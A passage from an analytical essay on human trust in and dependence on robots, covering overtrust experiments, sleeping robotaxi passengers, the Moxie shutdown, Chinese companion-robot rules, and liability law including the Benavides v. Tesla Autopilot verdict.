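Fear can't explain the results of Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*. They invited 40 people to a house where a home companion robot behaved either correctly or erratically, then asked them to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant pot and log into a password-protected laptop. The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 89.4% of people complied, but the figure is probably the share of instructions that participants followed.

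People who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they complied with its requests about as often as the others. Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour therefore matters here. Compliance did differ significantly depending on whether the effect of a request could be undone.

The university owned both the house and the robot, so guests may have assumed that the researchers had put the letters there for the experiment and wouldn't mind what happened to the plant. Probably few of them would have thrown away their own post at home. The experiment is good evidence that people follow strange instructions from a robot in somebody else's house, and visitors to a hospital or a shop are in a similar position.

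Newer studies examine advice that people might really follow at home. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to accept the robot's recommendation, and most often explained the conflict by assuming the person had forgotten or overlooked something. They did so whether the robot's communication was low or high in transparency.

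Preferring the robot isn't necessarily a mistake, although the paper calls it overtrust. If a robot records each pill as it dispenses it, its log may well be more accurate than a tired relative's memory. Relying on the log becomes overtrust when people think it is more reliable than it is. For example, the log may show that the robot dispensed a pill but not whether anyone swallowed it, so a relative who says "I saw her spit it out" has better evidence.

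### Apologies and explanations

Makers also want people to keep using a robot after it makes a mistake. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, Wagner's group had a robot apologise, promise to do better or give an extra reason to trust it. Each could restore trust if offered when the robot next asked the person to follow it, but not if offered immediately after the mistake. In another simulated emergency, Nayyar (2020) found that explanations made people more likely to follow the robot, though stopping to explain can slow an evacuation.

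*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes a more everyday test, in which participants count medication while robots deliver it to patients' rooms. Before each delivery, the participant chooses whether to let the robot go alone or steer it by remote control, and this choice is a direct measure of reliance. After a failure, the robot gives a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

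Restoring trust in a robot is good only if the robot deserves it. Suppose a delivery robot drops a patient's medicine because its gripper is worn. If its apology persuades the nurse to send it out again with the same gripper, her trust has become less accurate. An explanation that identifies the worn gripper is more useful, because she can stop giving the robot heavy bottles until somebody repairs the gripper. A promise from the robot to do better is useful only if an engineer intends to carry it out.

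Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, argue that designers should aim for trust that matches a robot's skills. They want robots to interpret human actions accurately and communicate their own intentions clearly. This could help a nurse who sees a robot hesitate at a door understand what it is about to do. But the healthcare experiment suggests that giving people more information is not always enough to correct their trust, so makers should test whether their explanations change what people do.

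### Asleep in a robotaxi

Most of these experiments were short and used robots that were new to the participants. In ordinary use, some robotaxi passengers rely on the car enough to fall asleep. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride home from a party in Los Angeles. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip had ended.

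Police and firefighters in Austin use the term "sleepers" for 911 calls about passengers asleep in robotaxis. The city recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). San Francisco officials had earlier told the state regulator about three 911 calls in a couple of months for unresponsive passengers of Cruise, a rival service, as Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* reported.

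A passenger who falls asleep isn't placing too much trust in the car's driving. Passengers have no duty to watch the road, unlike a safety driver, whose inattention can kill someone. Waymo's safety record, described earlier, also gives passengers good reason to think they are at least as safe as with a human driver. Someone who naps in an ordinary taxi relies on the driver in the same way, and few people would call that foolish.

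But a taxi driver can also shake a sleeping passenger's shoulder and notice if she is seriously ill. A robotaxi passenger who assumes that somebody will do this trusts that part of the service too much, even if she is right to trust the driving. A remote assistant can speak to her and look through the interior camera, but may be unable to tell whether she is breathing. Austin's dispatchers then have to treat the call as a possible heart attack.

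Only about 3% of these calls, or roughly three out of 99, end with a trip to hospital. Because some people do need hospital, Waymo can't simply tell its staff to stop calling, but the other 96 or so calls still occupy crews that someone else may need. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told the newspaper that a company loses much of its incentive to act when someone else takes on the responsibility. He thinks local governments are heavily subsidising the industry.

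Smith's point is persuasive because Waymo chose to run a taxi service with no staff in the car and could easily foresee drowsy passengers late at night. The company can't reasonably blame people for sleeping in a quiet car with soft music playing. It could try a vibrating seat or a sensor that detects breathing. Robotaxi companies already pay gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open, so they could perhaps pay trained people to check on sleepers when the camera shows normal breathing. A passenger who gets too drunk to wake up bears some responsibility for the wasted call, but the company still has a duty to plan for him.

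Kasendar said that the experience made him more likely to use Waymo, which he already rode four or five times a week. In Baier's terms, he relied on the car to get him home, but he could trust the assistant who kept trying to wake him, and would have had reason to feel betrayed if she had seen him unconscious and ignored him.

### Who answers for overtrust

A company that creates excessive trust in its robot is responsible for the harm that trust causes, as well as for mechanical failures. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots look and act authoritative, with emergency lights and forceful gestures, because people often ignore alarms. He also says it is better to have no evacuation robots than ones that may increase the danger. Companies should therefore make a robot authoritative only if it won't increase the danger. If such a robot sends people into a dead end, the company that designed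 it can't blame them for obeying, just as someone who puts on a fire officer's uniform couldn't.

A robot's name can also lead people to trust it too much. Robinette asked whether people would leave their babies with a robot if it had a sign calling it a "child-care robot". Such a sign is a claim about the robot's purpose. If the maker warns on page 40 of the manual against leaving a child alone with the robot, it has given buyers two contradictory messages and made the more dangerous one easier to see. The names of driver-assistance systems raise the same question, and lawyers have used the name "Autopilot" as evidence in court.

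The deployer can also encourage excessive trust. When a mall invites children to hug a humanoid robot, it implies to their parents that the robot is safe to touch, whatever the manufacturer's manual says. If the mall never checked that the robot was safe, it should bear much of the blame for an injury, and the parents very little.

A user is still at fault if they had clear evidence against relying on the robot and enough time to act on it. Suppose a robot has a sign that says "child-care robot", and its owner leaves her baby on the floor beside it after watching it knock over chairs all week. The sign doesn't excuse her, because she has seen what the robot does. The people in the staged fire had also seen the robot fail, but they had only moments to decide, and the other route was full of smoke.

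Some requests are plainly wrong however reliable the robot is. If a lodger's letters are lying on the table and a robot tells the landlord to throw them away, he can know without understanding robotics that he should ask the lodger first. He may feel that the robot made the decision, as *The Development of Overtrust* suggests people do, but he is no less responsible for throwing the letters away.

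Blaming the user also doesn't excuse the maker. The mother who ignored the broken chairs was careless, but the company that printed the sign gave her a reason to buy the robot for her baby. The company can much more easily prevent the next case, because it can find out what buyers believe before it sells the robot. It could show a hundred parents the robot and its advertising and ask whether they would leave a toddler alone with it. If thirty say yes and the robot isn't safe enough for that, the company can no longer claim it couldn't have foreseen such misuse.

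## Dependence on robots and what is owed to people who depend on them

A person depends on a robot when losing it would leave them without a skill, a service or a relationship they have come to need. This is different from trust, which concerns how well the robot will do something. A family can trust a robot only as much as its performance warrants and still be badly hurt when they lose it. A man may depend on a lifting robot he considers unreliable, because nobody else comes to get him out of bed.

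### Losing a skill

Bainbridge pointed out that people who supervise automated systems lose skills they stop practising. A robot that cooks every evening could have the same effect on someone who used to cook. HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, part of a guide to values in human-robot interaction, describes focus groups whose members worried about losing skills such as cooking and reasoning. One participant wondered whether people might gain new and perhaps better skills in exchange. The groups discussed these possibilities but didn't measure them.

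Some of the best figures come from medicine and concern software without a body. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. But if the AI caused the drop, the doctors lost skill within months, which could have happened even if they trusted the AI no more than it deserved.

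Losing an ability matters most when the person will need it again and can't easily regain it. Few people regret being unable to wash clothes by hand, but an older woman who stops using the stairs because a robot fetches everything may lose the strength to climb them and may never regain it.

### Needing the service

People can also come to need a robot without losing any ability. Suppose a robot starts helping a man with weak legs out of bed, which he could never do alone. For the first few weeks, his daughter still comes every morning in case it fails. A few months later, she takes a job in another city, and the care agency gives his visits to another client. He now needs the robot because the people who could have replaced it are no longer available.

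The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay describes people as part of chains of dependency, in which carers also rely on others for wages and rest. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, adds that when an AI system replaces part of a chain, the rest of it changes, often without anyone noticing. For example, a daughter might truthfully say that her father is managing better than ever and still miss this kind of dependence.

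### Becoming attached

The soldiers who mourned their Packbots knew that the robots couldn't suffer, so people can become attached to a machine without being mistaken about what it is. Living with a robot doesn't always lead to attachment, either. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, De Graaf and colleagues (2017) put 70 robots in people's homes for six months and asked those who refused or abandoned them why. They concluded that enjoyment and ease of use attract people at first, but that people keep using a robot only if it is useful.

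There is better evidence on emotional dependence for chatbots than for robots. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more each day also tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, because lonely people may use chatbots more. Four weeks is also a short time to study a relationship. A robot that children can hug might produce stronger attachment than a chatbot, or its clumsiness might put people off.

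Lifelike companion humanoids are too new for anyone to have studied their owners over several years. The Chinese company UBTech launched its U1 series on 30 June 2026, at 119,800 yuan (about $17,600) for a partial body and 169,800 yuan for a full one. According to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026), the company had more than 13,361 pre-orders within about a week, over ten times its sales of full-size humanoids in 2025. Thousands of people may therefore become attached to these robots before researchers know how common such attachment is or how long it lasts.

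### The closure of Moxie

Paolo Pirjanian, a former chief technology officer of the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, founded Embodied in 2016. He considered robots for older people but thought he could help children sooner. In IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*, he says that parents' difficulties were "super high", especially for those with an autistic child, and that the families he spoke to needed help.

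Embodied's robot, Moxie, was for children aged five to ten and cost $799. It had a large face that kept eye contact and a soft body for hugging. Children began with a series of "missions" meant to help them and the robot get to know each other. After that, Moxie told jokes, played games and talked with them about their interests and feelings. It needed a constant connection to Embodied's servers to hold a conversation.

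In early December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing, after an investor who was due to lead a funding round withdrew at the last minute. Its *Closing FAQs* told families that Moxie would probably stop working within days, though the company didn't know exactly when. The app for parents would close too, the warranties would end, and no staff would be left to answer questions. Families who were paying by instalments had to contact the lender about the remaining balance, so some could have kept paying for a robot that no longer worked.

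Embodied offered no refunds. It said that if somebody bought the company or its assets, it would try to give priority to people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days, some of them as a holiday present. It promised to delete the children's data securely unless somebody bought the company, in which case the buyer would receive the data. The terms of service allowed Embodied to end the service at any time without warning, and it described the notice it gave as "a courtesy".

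Embodied also gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure, written as if from the Global Robotics Lab, the organisation in Moxie's backstory. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that some parents filmed themselves breaking the news and that the videos spread on TikTok. AppleInsider's *the death of a robot designed for autistic children* compares the loss, for a child, to a death in the family. These reports show that some children were very upset, but not how many or for how long.

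Embodied had told families that nobody could replicate its cloud services locally, but within weeks Pirjanian announced OpenMoxie, free software that let an owner run a substitute server on a home computer. The robot first needed a final update from Embodied, and conversation still required an account with an outside AI provider. A parent comfortable with software could keep Moxie talking, though perhaps not exactly as before. Other families had to find help or accept the loss.

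OpenMoxie offers the most useful lesson, because Embodied could have prepared this way to keep the robots working while it still had money and staff. AppleInsider draws a different lesson, that such robots should run their AI on the device. That would protect owners better, but a processor powerful enough for open-ended conversation could have raised the price of an already expensive toy. Tested server software, ready for release if the company failed, would probably have cost much less.

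### From reliance to duty

Embodied could hardly have paid refunds it had no money for, but it may have owed families something long before December 2024. The argument for such a duty goes like this:

1. A provider invites people to rely on its robot.
2. Relying on the robot makes them vulnerable to its withdrawal.
3. Someone who invites others to become vulnerable to their decisions should take reasonable steps to protect them.
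4. So the provider owes its users notice, continued service or help to leave.

The third premise draws on Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), which argues that our special duties to family, friends and clients come from how vulnerable they are to what we do. On this view, a provider has duties even if it never promised anything, and these duties become part of its role responsibility, like a manufacturer's duty to warn.

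Embodied clearly meets the first premise, since it designed the missions to build a relationship and marketed the robot to struggling families. A company that makes bomb-disposal robots doesn't invite soldiers to love them, so it owes the soldiers much less if they do. But a company that never openly invites attachment is still responsible if it can see from its own data that thousands of owners talk to their robot every night and it adjusts the robot to keep them talking.

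The second premise is true only if leaving is hard. A hospital that can replace one supplier's delivery robots with another's within a week is barely vulnerable. The man with weak legs is in danger on the first morning without his robot. For an attached child, an identical robot may not replace the old one if it doesn't remember her. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reports that when Amazon ended service for its patrol robot Astro, it promised buyers a $2,349.99 refund and a $300 credit. That seems fair to someone who wanted a mobile security camera, but a refund would have done little for a grieving six-year-old.

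Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. A company can reply that its users consented. Parents who bought Embodied's robot accepted terms that allowed the service to end without notice. But the children didn't accept anything, and a parent who signs on the day of purchase can't yet know how attached the child will become. A clause in the terms also counts for little when the product introduces itself as a friend. Consent would matter much more if the company had written on the box that it guaranteed the service for only two years. An adult who bought the robot anyway could fairly expect little more than two years of service and a reminder before it ended.

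Another reply is that everyone depends on tools. People who wear glasses may be helpless without them, yet an optician who retires doesn't wrong his customers. But their glasses keep working, and another optician can make the next pair. Depending on a robot that needs its maker's servers is more like depending on electricity. Many countries restrict when a supplier may cut off a vulnerable household because dependence on electricity is so ordinary.

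Care robots can also make people less dependent on one another. A disabled woman who no longer has to wait for a carer before she can get to the toilet has gained a great deal, and it would be wrong to describe this only as dependence on a machine. HRI Value Compass observes that the dependence moves from people to the robot. That is a good reason to build such robots, but it also makes the sudden withdrawal of a robot worse, because the carer may no longer be available. Strict duties could put companies off making these robots at all, so the duties have to be affordable. Giving notice costs little, but guaranteeing years of service could ruin a small firm.

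A provider's obligations therefore depend on what the person would lose. Someone who is losing strength or skill needs regular chances to practise while the robot still works. The man with weak legs needs the service to continue until a carer or another machine takes over, because a warning without a replacement is almost useless to him. A child who is attached to the robot probably needs time to say goodbye, and perhaps a way to keep it running in a reduced form.

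### Care and appropriate relationships

The ethics of care treats dependence as a normal part of life, not a failing, because everyone relies at some time on the skill and good will of others. Parks applies this view to robots by asking whether a machine strengthens or weakens the ways people notice and meet one another's needs. He uses four phases of care from the political theorist Joan Tronto: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently, and letting the person cared for respond. Embodied's closure failed this test most plainly in the last phase, because nobody would have been there to answer families who wrote back.

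Parks thinks a good robot works as a "care prosthesis", which helps a carer without replacing the relationship. Parks's example is QT, a child-sized humanoid for autism therapy. A therapist plans each session and stays in the room, and the session ends with practice between people. In trials, eye contact and turn-taking with human therapists increased after several sessions. In *Improving social skills in children with ASD using a long-term, in-home social robot*, Scassellati and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect at home, where twelve autistic children used a robot for 30 minutes a day for a month and got better at sharing attention with adults when the robot wasn't there. A child who can use these skills without the robot loses less if it becomes unavailable.

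The prosthesis idea fits less well when there is no relationship to support. Parks objects to machines that claim to replace human care entirely, but a widower with no visitors may have no human care for a robot to replace. Some people would also rather be washed by a machine than by a stranger. Parks's worry is much more serious if relatives or care home staff use the robot as a reason to visit less.

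Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) reach similar conclusions about software assistants in *The Code That Binds Us*. They judge users' relationships with these assistants by four values: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. They warn against assistants that harm users directly, limit their personal development, exploit their emotional dependence or make them materially dependent without enough commitment to their needs. The last of these describes Moxie's closure almost exactly. Carli, Najjar and Al-Thani (2024), in *Human-Agent Interaction and Human Dependency*, likewise argue that designers of chatbots and robots should not exploit people's tendency to become attached.

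These warnings apply to robots, but a framework designed for one user and an assistant needs some additions for a machine with a body. A robot may serve a whole household, so the parent who cancels the subscription may not be the person who loves it. If a robot is physically supporting someone, a failed connection can cause a fall. And unlike an app, which disappears from the phone when it shuts down, a Moxie that has stopped working stays in the child's bedroom until somebody decides what to do with it.

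### China's companion-robot initiative

On 4 July 2026, four days after UBTech's launch, two Chinese industry bodies called for responsible development of companion humanoids. China Daily describes a joint initiative by the China Humanoid Robotics Committee of 100 and the China Machinery Industry Federation, while 法治日报 reports two texts issued that day, one from the committee and one from the federation's robot branch. On 3 July, *DroidUp CEO Warns of Ethical Risks Around Emotional Companion Robots* (Hu, 2026) quoted the head of a robot maker that is a rival of UBTech on the risks and controversies of the business.

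In the initiative, trade bodies ask companies to build safety and ethics into design, research, advertising and use, to protect privacy and to prevent physical injury, according to 第一财经. Including advertising was sensible, because companies use it to invite people to rely on their products. But the published summaries mention no duty to give notice, keep a service running or help users leave, and the initiative is not binding. UBTech has said that its robots offer "emotional companionship" and are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". That statement is a weak safeguard if a robot's skin, face and conversation suggest otherwise.

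The government has since gone further, with rules for AI companion services that took effect on 15 July. Xinhua (2026) reports that they require platforms to detect emotional distress and limit excessive use. The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, see them as part of a wider set of measures that extends from chat services to virtual characters and robots. On 30 November the science ministry issued ethical guidelines for robot research and development. According to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*, these require developers to assess users' attachment and difficulty in leaving, and to give users a way to end the relationship. They also forbid optimising for longer use or stronger attachment.

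Two days later the industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard for humanoids. It would forbid robots to encourage emotional dependence and would let users turn off the emotional mode with one touch, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. The ministry has allowed 18 months for drafting, and UBTech is among the manufacturers taking part, according to El Comercio's *China lanzará ley para limitar el “acompañamiento emocional excesivo” de robots humanoides*.

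A ban on encouraging dependence could reduce the number of people who are hurt later, but it will be hard to enforce because the features that make a robot pleasant company, such as remembering its owner's birthday, also encourage attachment. An off switch is useful to a person who wants to stop using a robot, but the children who had a Moxie faced losing theirs because the company that made it shut down.

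One of the ministry's proposals comes closer to their case. TRT Haber's *Çin, insanların robotlara aşık olmasını önlemek için yeni kurallar hazırladı* reports that the ministry wants companionship and safety functions, particularly those for older people, to remain available without a paywall. This could stop a company from waiting until a widow is attached to her robot and then charging her to keep talking to it, but it wouldn't help her if the company went bankrupt. European tour operators have to arrange protection against their own insolvency so that stranded holidaymakers can get home. A similar fund for companion and care robots could pay to run the servers for a few months and to release software like OpenMoxie.

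## How courts and statutes divide liability

Courts need a reason to make a particular party pay for an injury, whereas a fund for stranded robot owners would pay whether or not anybody had done wrong. The usual reasons are that the party was negligent, employed someone who was, or made a defective product. Each works less well when a robot has learned its behaviour, when an update can change it, or when somebody far away partly controls the robot.

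### Negligence and employers

A person is negligent in law if they owed someone a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused harm. The American judge Learned Hand put the standard of care into a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a solid barrier at a robot show costs $200 a day. Without it, there is a 1 in 500 chance each day that a kick injures someone, and the average injury costs $150,000. The expected loss is $300 a day, so the organiser should put up the barrier.

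Learned behaviour makes P hard to estimate. An organiser can rehearse a fixed routine, but a robot that reacts to the crowd will meet situations that nobody rehearsed, and an update the night before can make the rehearsal worthless. If the maker has good figures that the organiser has never seen, a court would have to decide whether the organiser should have asked for them.

The rule that an employer pays for an employee's negligence works well when a teleoperator carelessly swings a robot's arm into a child. It helps much less when software chose the movement, because it applies only if an employee was careless. If a child had been hurt in Austin, and the remote assistant's "No" had been a reasonable answer to a bad picture, Waymo would not have been liable under this rule for the assistant's answer. The family would have had to show that the company itself was negligent or that the car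 was defective. The rule also often covers only employees, so it may not apply to a robot company that uses a contractor's staff.

### Three kinds of defect

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took every reasonable care. American law recognises three kinds of defect, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out under Florida law:

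- **A manufacturing defect** is a fault in one particular item, such as a cracked brake disc, that makes it differ from the intended design.
- **A design defect** affects the whole product line. A design can be defective because the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, even when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. It can also be defective because a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.
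- **A failure to warn** makes an otherwise sound product defective. The maker doesn't have to warn of obvious dangers.

The consumer test is hard to apply to humanoids because ordinary people have little experience with them and get many of their expectations from advertising. The other test requires an alternative design. If a trained policy makes a bad movement, the injured person's expert may have to show that different training data or a different score would have prevented it, which could mean retraining the robot.

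### A dropped phone in Key Largo

The order comes from *Benavides v. Tesla*, which led to the 2025 verdict mentioned earlier. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and, on that kind of road, limited its speed to 45 miles per hour. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. The display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

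About a minute later, the car reached a T-junction with a stop sign. McGee had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck a couple standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

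McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later agreed that he was responsible for driving safely and that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet. But he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already been locked out once, and one more chime would have locked him out again. Tesla recorded this misuse but neither gave him more training nor significantly restricted his use of the feature.

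### What the court let the jury decide

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. McGee settled with them separately and was not a defendant. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom allowed the claims for defective design and failure to warn to go to trial.

The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and similar roads, yet the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked it there, as General Motors did with its own system, and should have monitored drivers better. These main design claims didn't depend on how Tesla had trained its vision software. They are a useful model for people injured by robots, because it is much easier to show that a humanoid needed a speed limit or a locked gate than to identify the change in training that would have prevented a particular kick.

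On warnings, Tesla argued that everybody knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether this was obvious. The messages on the display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but didn't mention injury or death, so she regarded them as instructions, not warnings. The manual did mention death, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, failing to read a warning normally defeats a claim unless the manufacturer is to blame for that failure. The plaintiffs' expert said the electronic manual was hard to access, so Bloom left the question to the jury.

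She rejected the claim of a manufacturing defect. The plaintiffs had argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as one, since experts hadn't yet settled how to classify them. But they had no evidence that McGee's copy of Autopilot differed from what Tesla intended. The same reasoning would apply to most robots with a trained policy. Every robot of the same model runs the same policy, so a bad movement comes from the design they share, and the injured person has to meet the harder tests for a design defect. The classification is less clear for a robot that keeps learning in one family's home. It comes to differ from the others, but it may have left the factory as intended, and Florida requires the defect to have existed while the manufacturer still had the product.

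### From $129 million to $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) gives the damages as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, which makes $129 million. Tesla has to pay only its own share of that:

0.33 × $59 million = $19.47 million

0.33 × $70 million = $23.10 million

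These add up to $42.57 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of $242.57 million.

The 33% is best read as the jury's view of how much of the loss Tesla should bear, not how much blame it deserves. The case went to trial on strict liability, so the jury had to compare a driver's carelessness with a defect that could exist without any carelessness.

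Punitive damages depend on blame. According to Hanson Bridgett, the jury needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence to award them. Intentional misconduct meant that Tesla knew its conduct was wrong and very likely to injure someone, and went ahead anyway. Gross negligence meant conduct so reckless that it showed conscious indifference to people's lives or safety. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, written from the defence side, explains that the court let the jury decide this question because of evidence about how Tesla marketed Autopilot, combined with testimony about its design and warnings.

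The outcome also depended on who the victims were. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most American states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing from Tesla. The same defect can therefore cost a manufacturer tens of millions of dollars or nothing, depending on whether it kills a bystander or the user.

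### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The case was still pending on 9 November, when Curley (2026) reported that Tesla was urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness.

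Tesla had made the same case to Bloom in its motion for a new trial, arguing that McGee alone caused the crash, that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented it, and that carmakers don't insure the public against reckless drivers (Tesla, 2025). It also said that the plaintiffs' lawyers had distracted the jury with Elon Musk's predictions, other crashes and accusations about missing data.

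The claim about other cars is a good answer to the complaint that Autopilot should have braked, because Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the company made the product. But it doesn't answer the complaint that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off that road. For that complaint, the plaintiffs needed to show that McGee would probably have been watching the road if he had not thought a copilot was helping him, not that a car could have stopped at 62 miles per hour.

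Tesla's better argument is that the driver might have reached for the phone anyway, since people do that in ordinary cars. One of the plaintiffs' experts agreed that any claim about what he would have done without Autopilot would be speculative. But a civil claim requires proof only of what is probable, and the 23 lockouts are strong evidence of a habit that Tesla could see and could have interrupted. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore suggested switching off Autosteer for a week after three lockouts.

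In September 2026 the estate and Angulo told the appeals court that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026).

Supporters of the two sides disagree about whether the verdict against Tesla hurts innovation. Business groups argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature but not several others, and that companies will respond by leaving such features out. They add that the missing features had drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for nothing and cause a crash behind it. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products,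 according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026).

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot also made drivers less attentive, a danger that a car without Autopilot doesn't have. A company that introduces a new danger along with a benefit can reasonably be expected to control that danger. The business groups' worry would be fair if Autopilot only made drivers safer.

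The punitive damages are more vulnerable. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that they fit badly with strict liability because punitive damages require grievous fault and strict liability requires none. It says that Tesla met industry standards, kept improving its warnings, and was less at fault than McGee. It also cites *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in 2025 on facts the foundation considers similar. These are serious arguments, although a company can follow an industry standard and still ignore its own data about a particular customer.

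Even if punitive damages survive, the court may reduce them. Florida normally caps them at three times the compensation. The jury's $200 million is well under three times the full $129 million but well over three times Tesla's share. Tesla says the share is what counts, and so do the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of the compensation. If the compensation itself stays the same, the possible results are:

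| Decision on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla pays in total |
|---|---|---|
| Jury's award stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| None | $0 | $42.57 million |

Tesla has asked for a cut in the compensation too. It says the jury gave Angulo $16 million more than his lawyers had requested.

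### Naming the driver in advance

McGee was legally the driver throughout, so he was the obvious person to blame. When a car actually drives itself, legislators can decide beforehand who takes the driver's legal place.

Britain has the most complete scheme. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each self-driving car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself but is still responsible for things such as insurance. If the car signals them to take over and gives them enough time, they become responsible for the driving again. The Act requires safety principles under which these cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Companies commit an offence if they withhold safety information from regulators or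 market a car in ways that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

The Act wouldn't have excused McGee, because his car needed a driver who watched the road. The Act's marketing rules might have helped him more, because they are meant to prevent the kind of misunderstanding he described. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

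Under an older British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or work out whether the fault lay in a sensor, a control policy or an update. An insurer may refuse to cover an owner who failed to install an update that he knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. This rule makes sense when updates need the owner's permission, but it has little use when the company installs them overnight.

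Texas law is simpler. When an automated driving system is in control, traffic law treats the system's owner, or the company that holds the state's authorisation, as the operator. This establishes who broke the law when a driverless car passes a stopped school bus, but not who must compensate a child who is injured. Naming an operator also has little effect if the state doesn't act on the violations.

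Until July 2026, police in California had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule. Since then, they have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice isn't a fine, and its value depends on whether the department counts the notices and restricts companies that receive too many. Such a system would be similar to the penalty points that Koopman proposes for driverless fleets.

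These laws cover only vehicles on roads, so they don't make any company responsible for a humanoid in a mall. Legislators could take the same approach to such robots. For example, a city could require each robot that performs in public to have a named operator who is responsible for its movements, whichever firm owns it.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers robots of every kind. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable without fault, but it also deals directly with several problems that learned behaviour creates.

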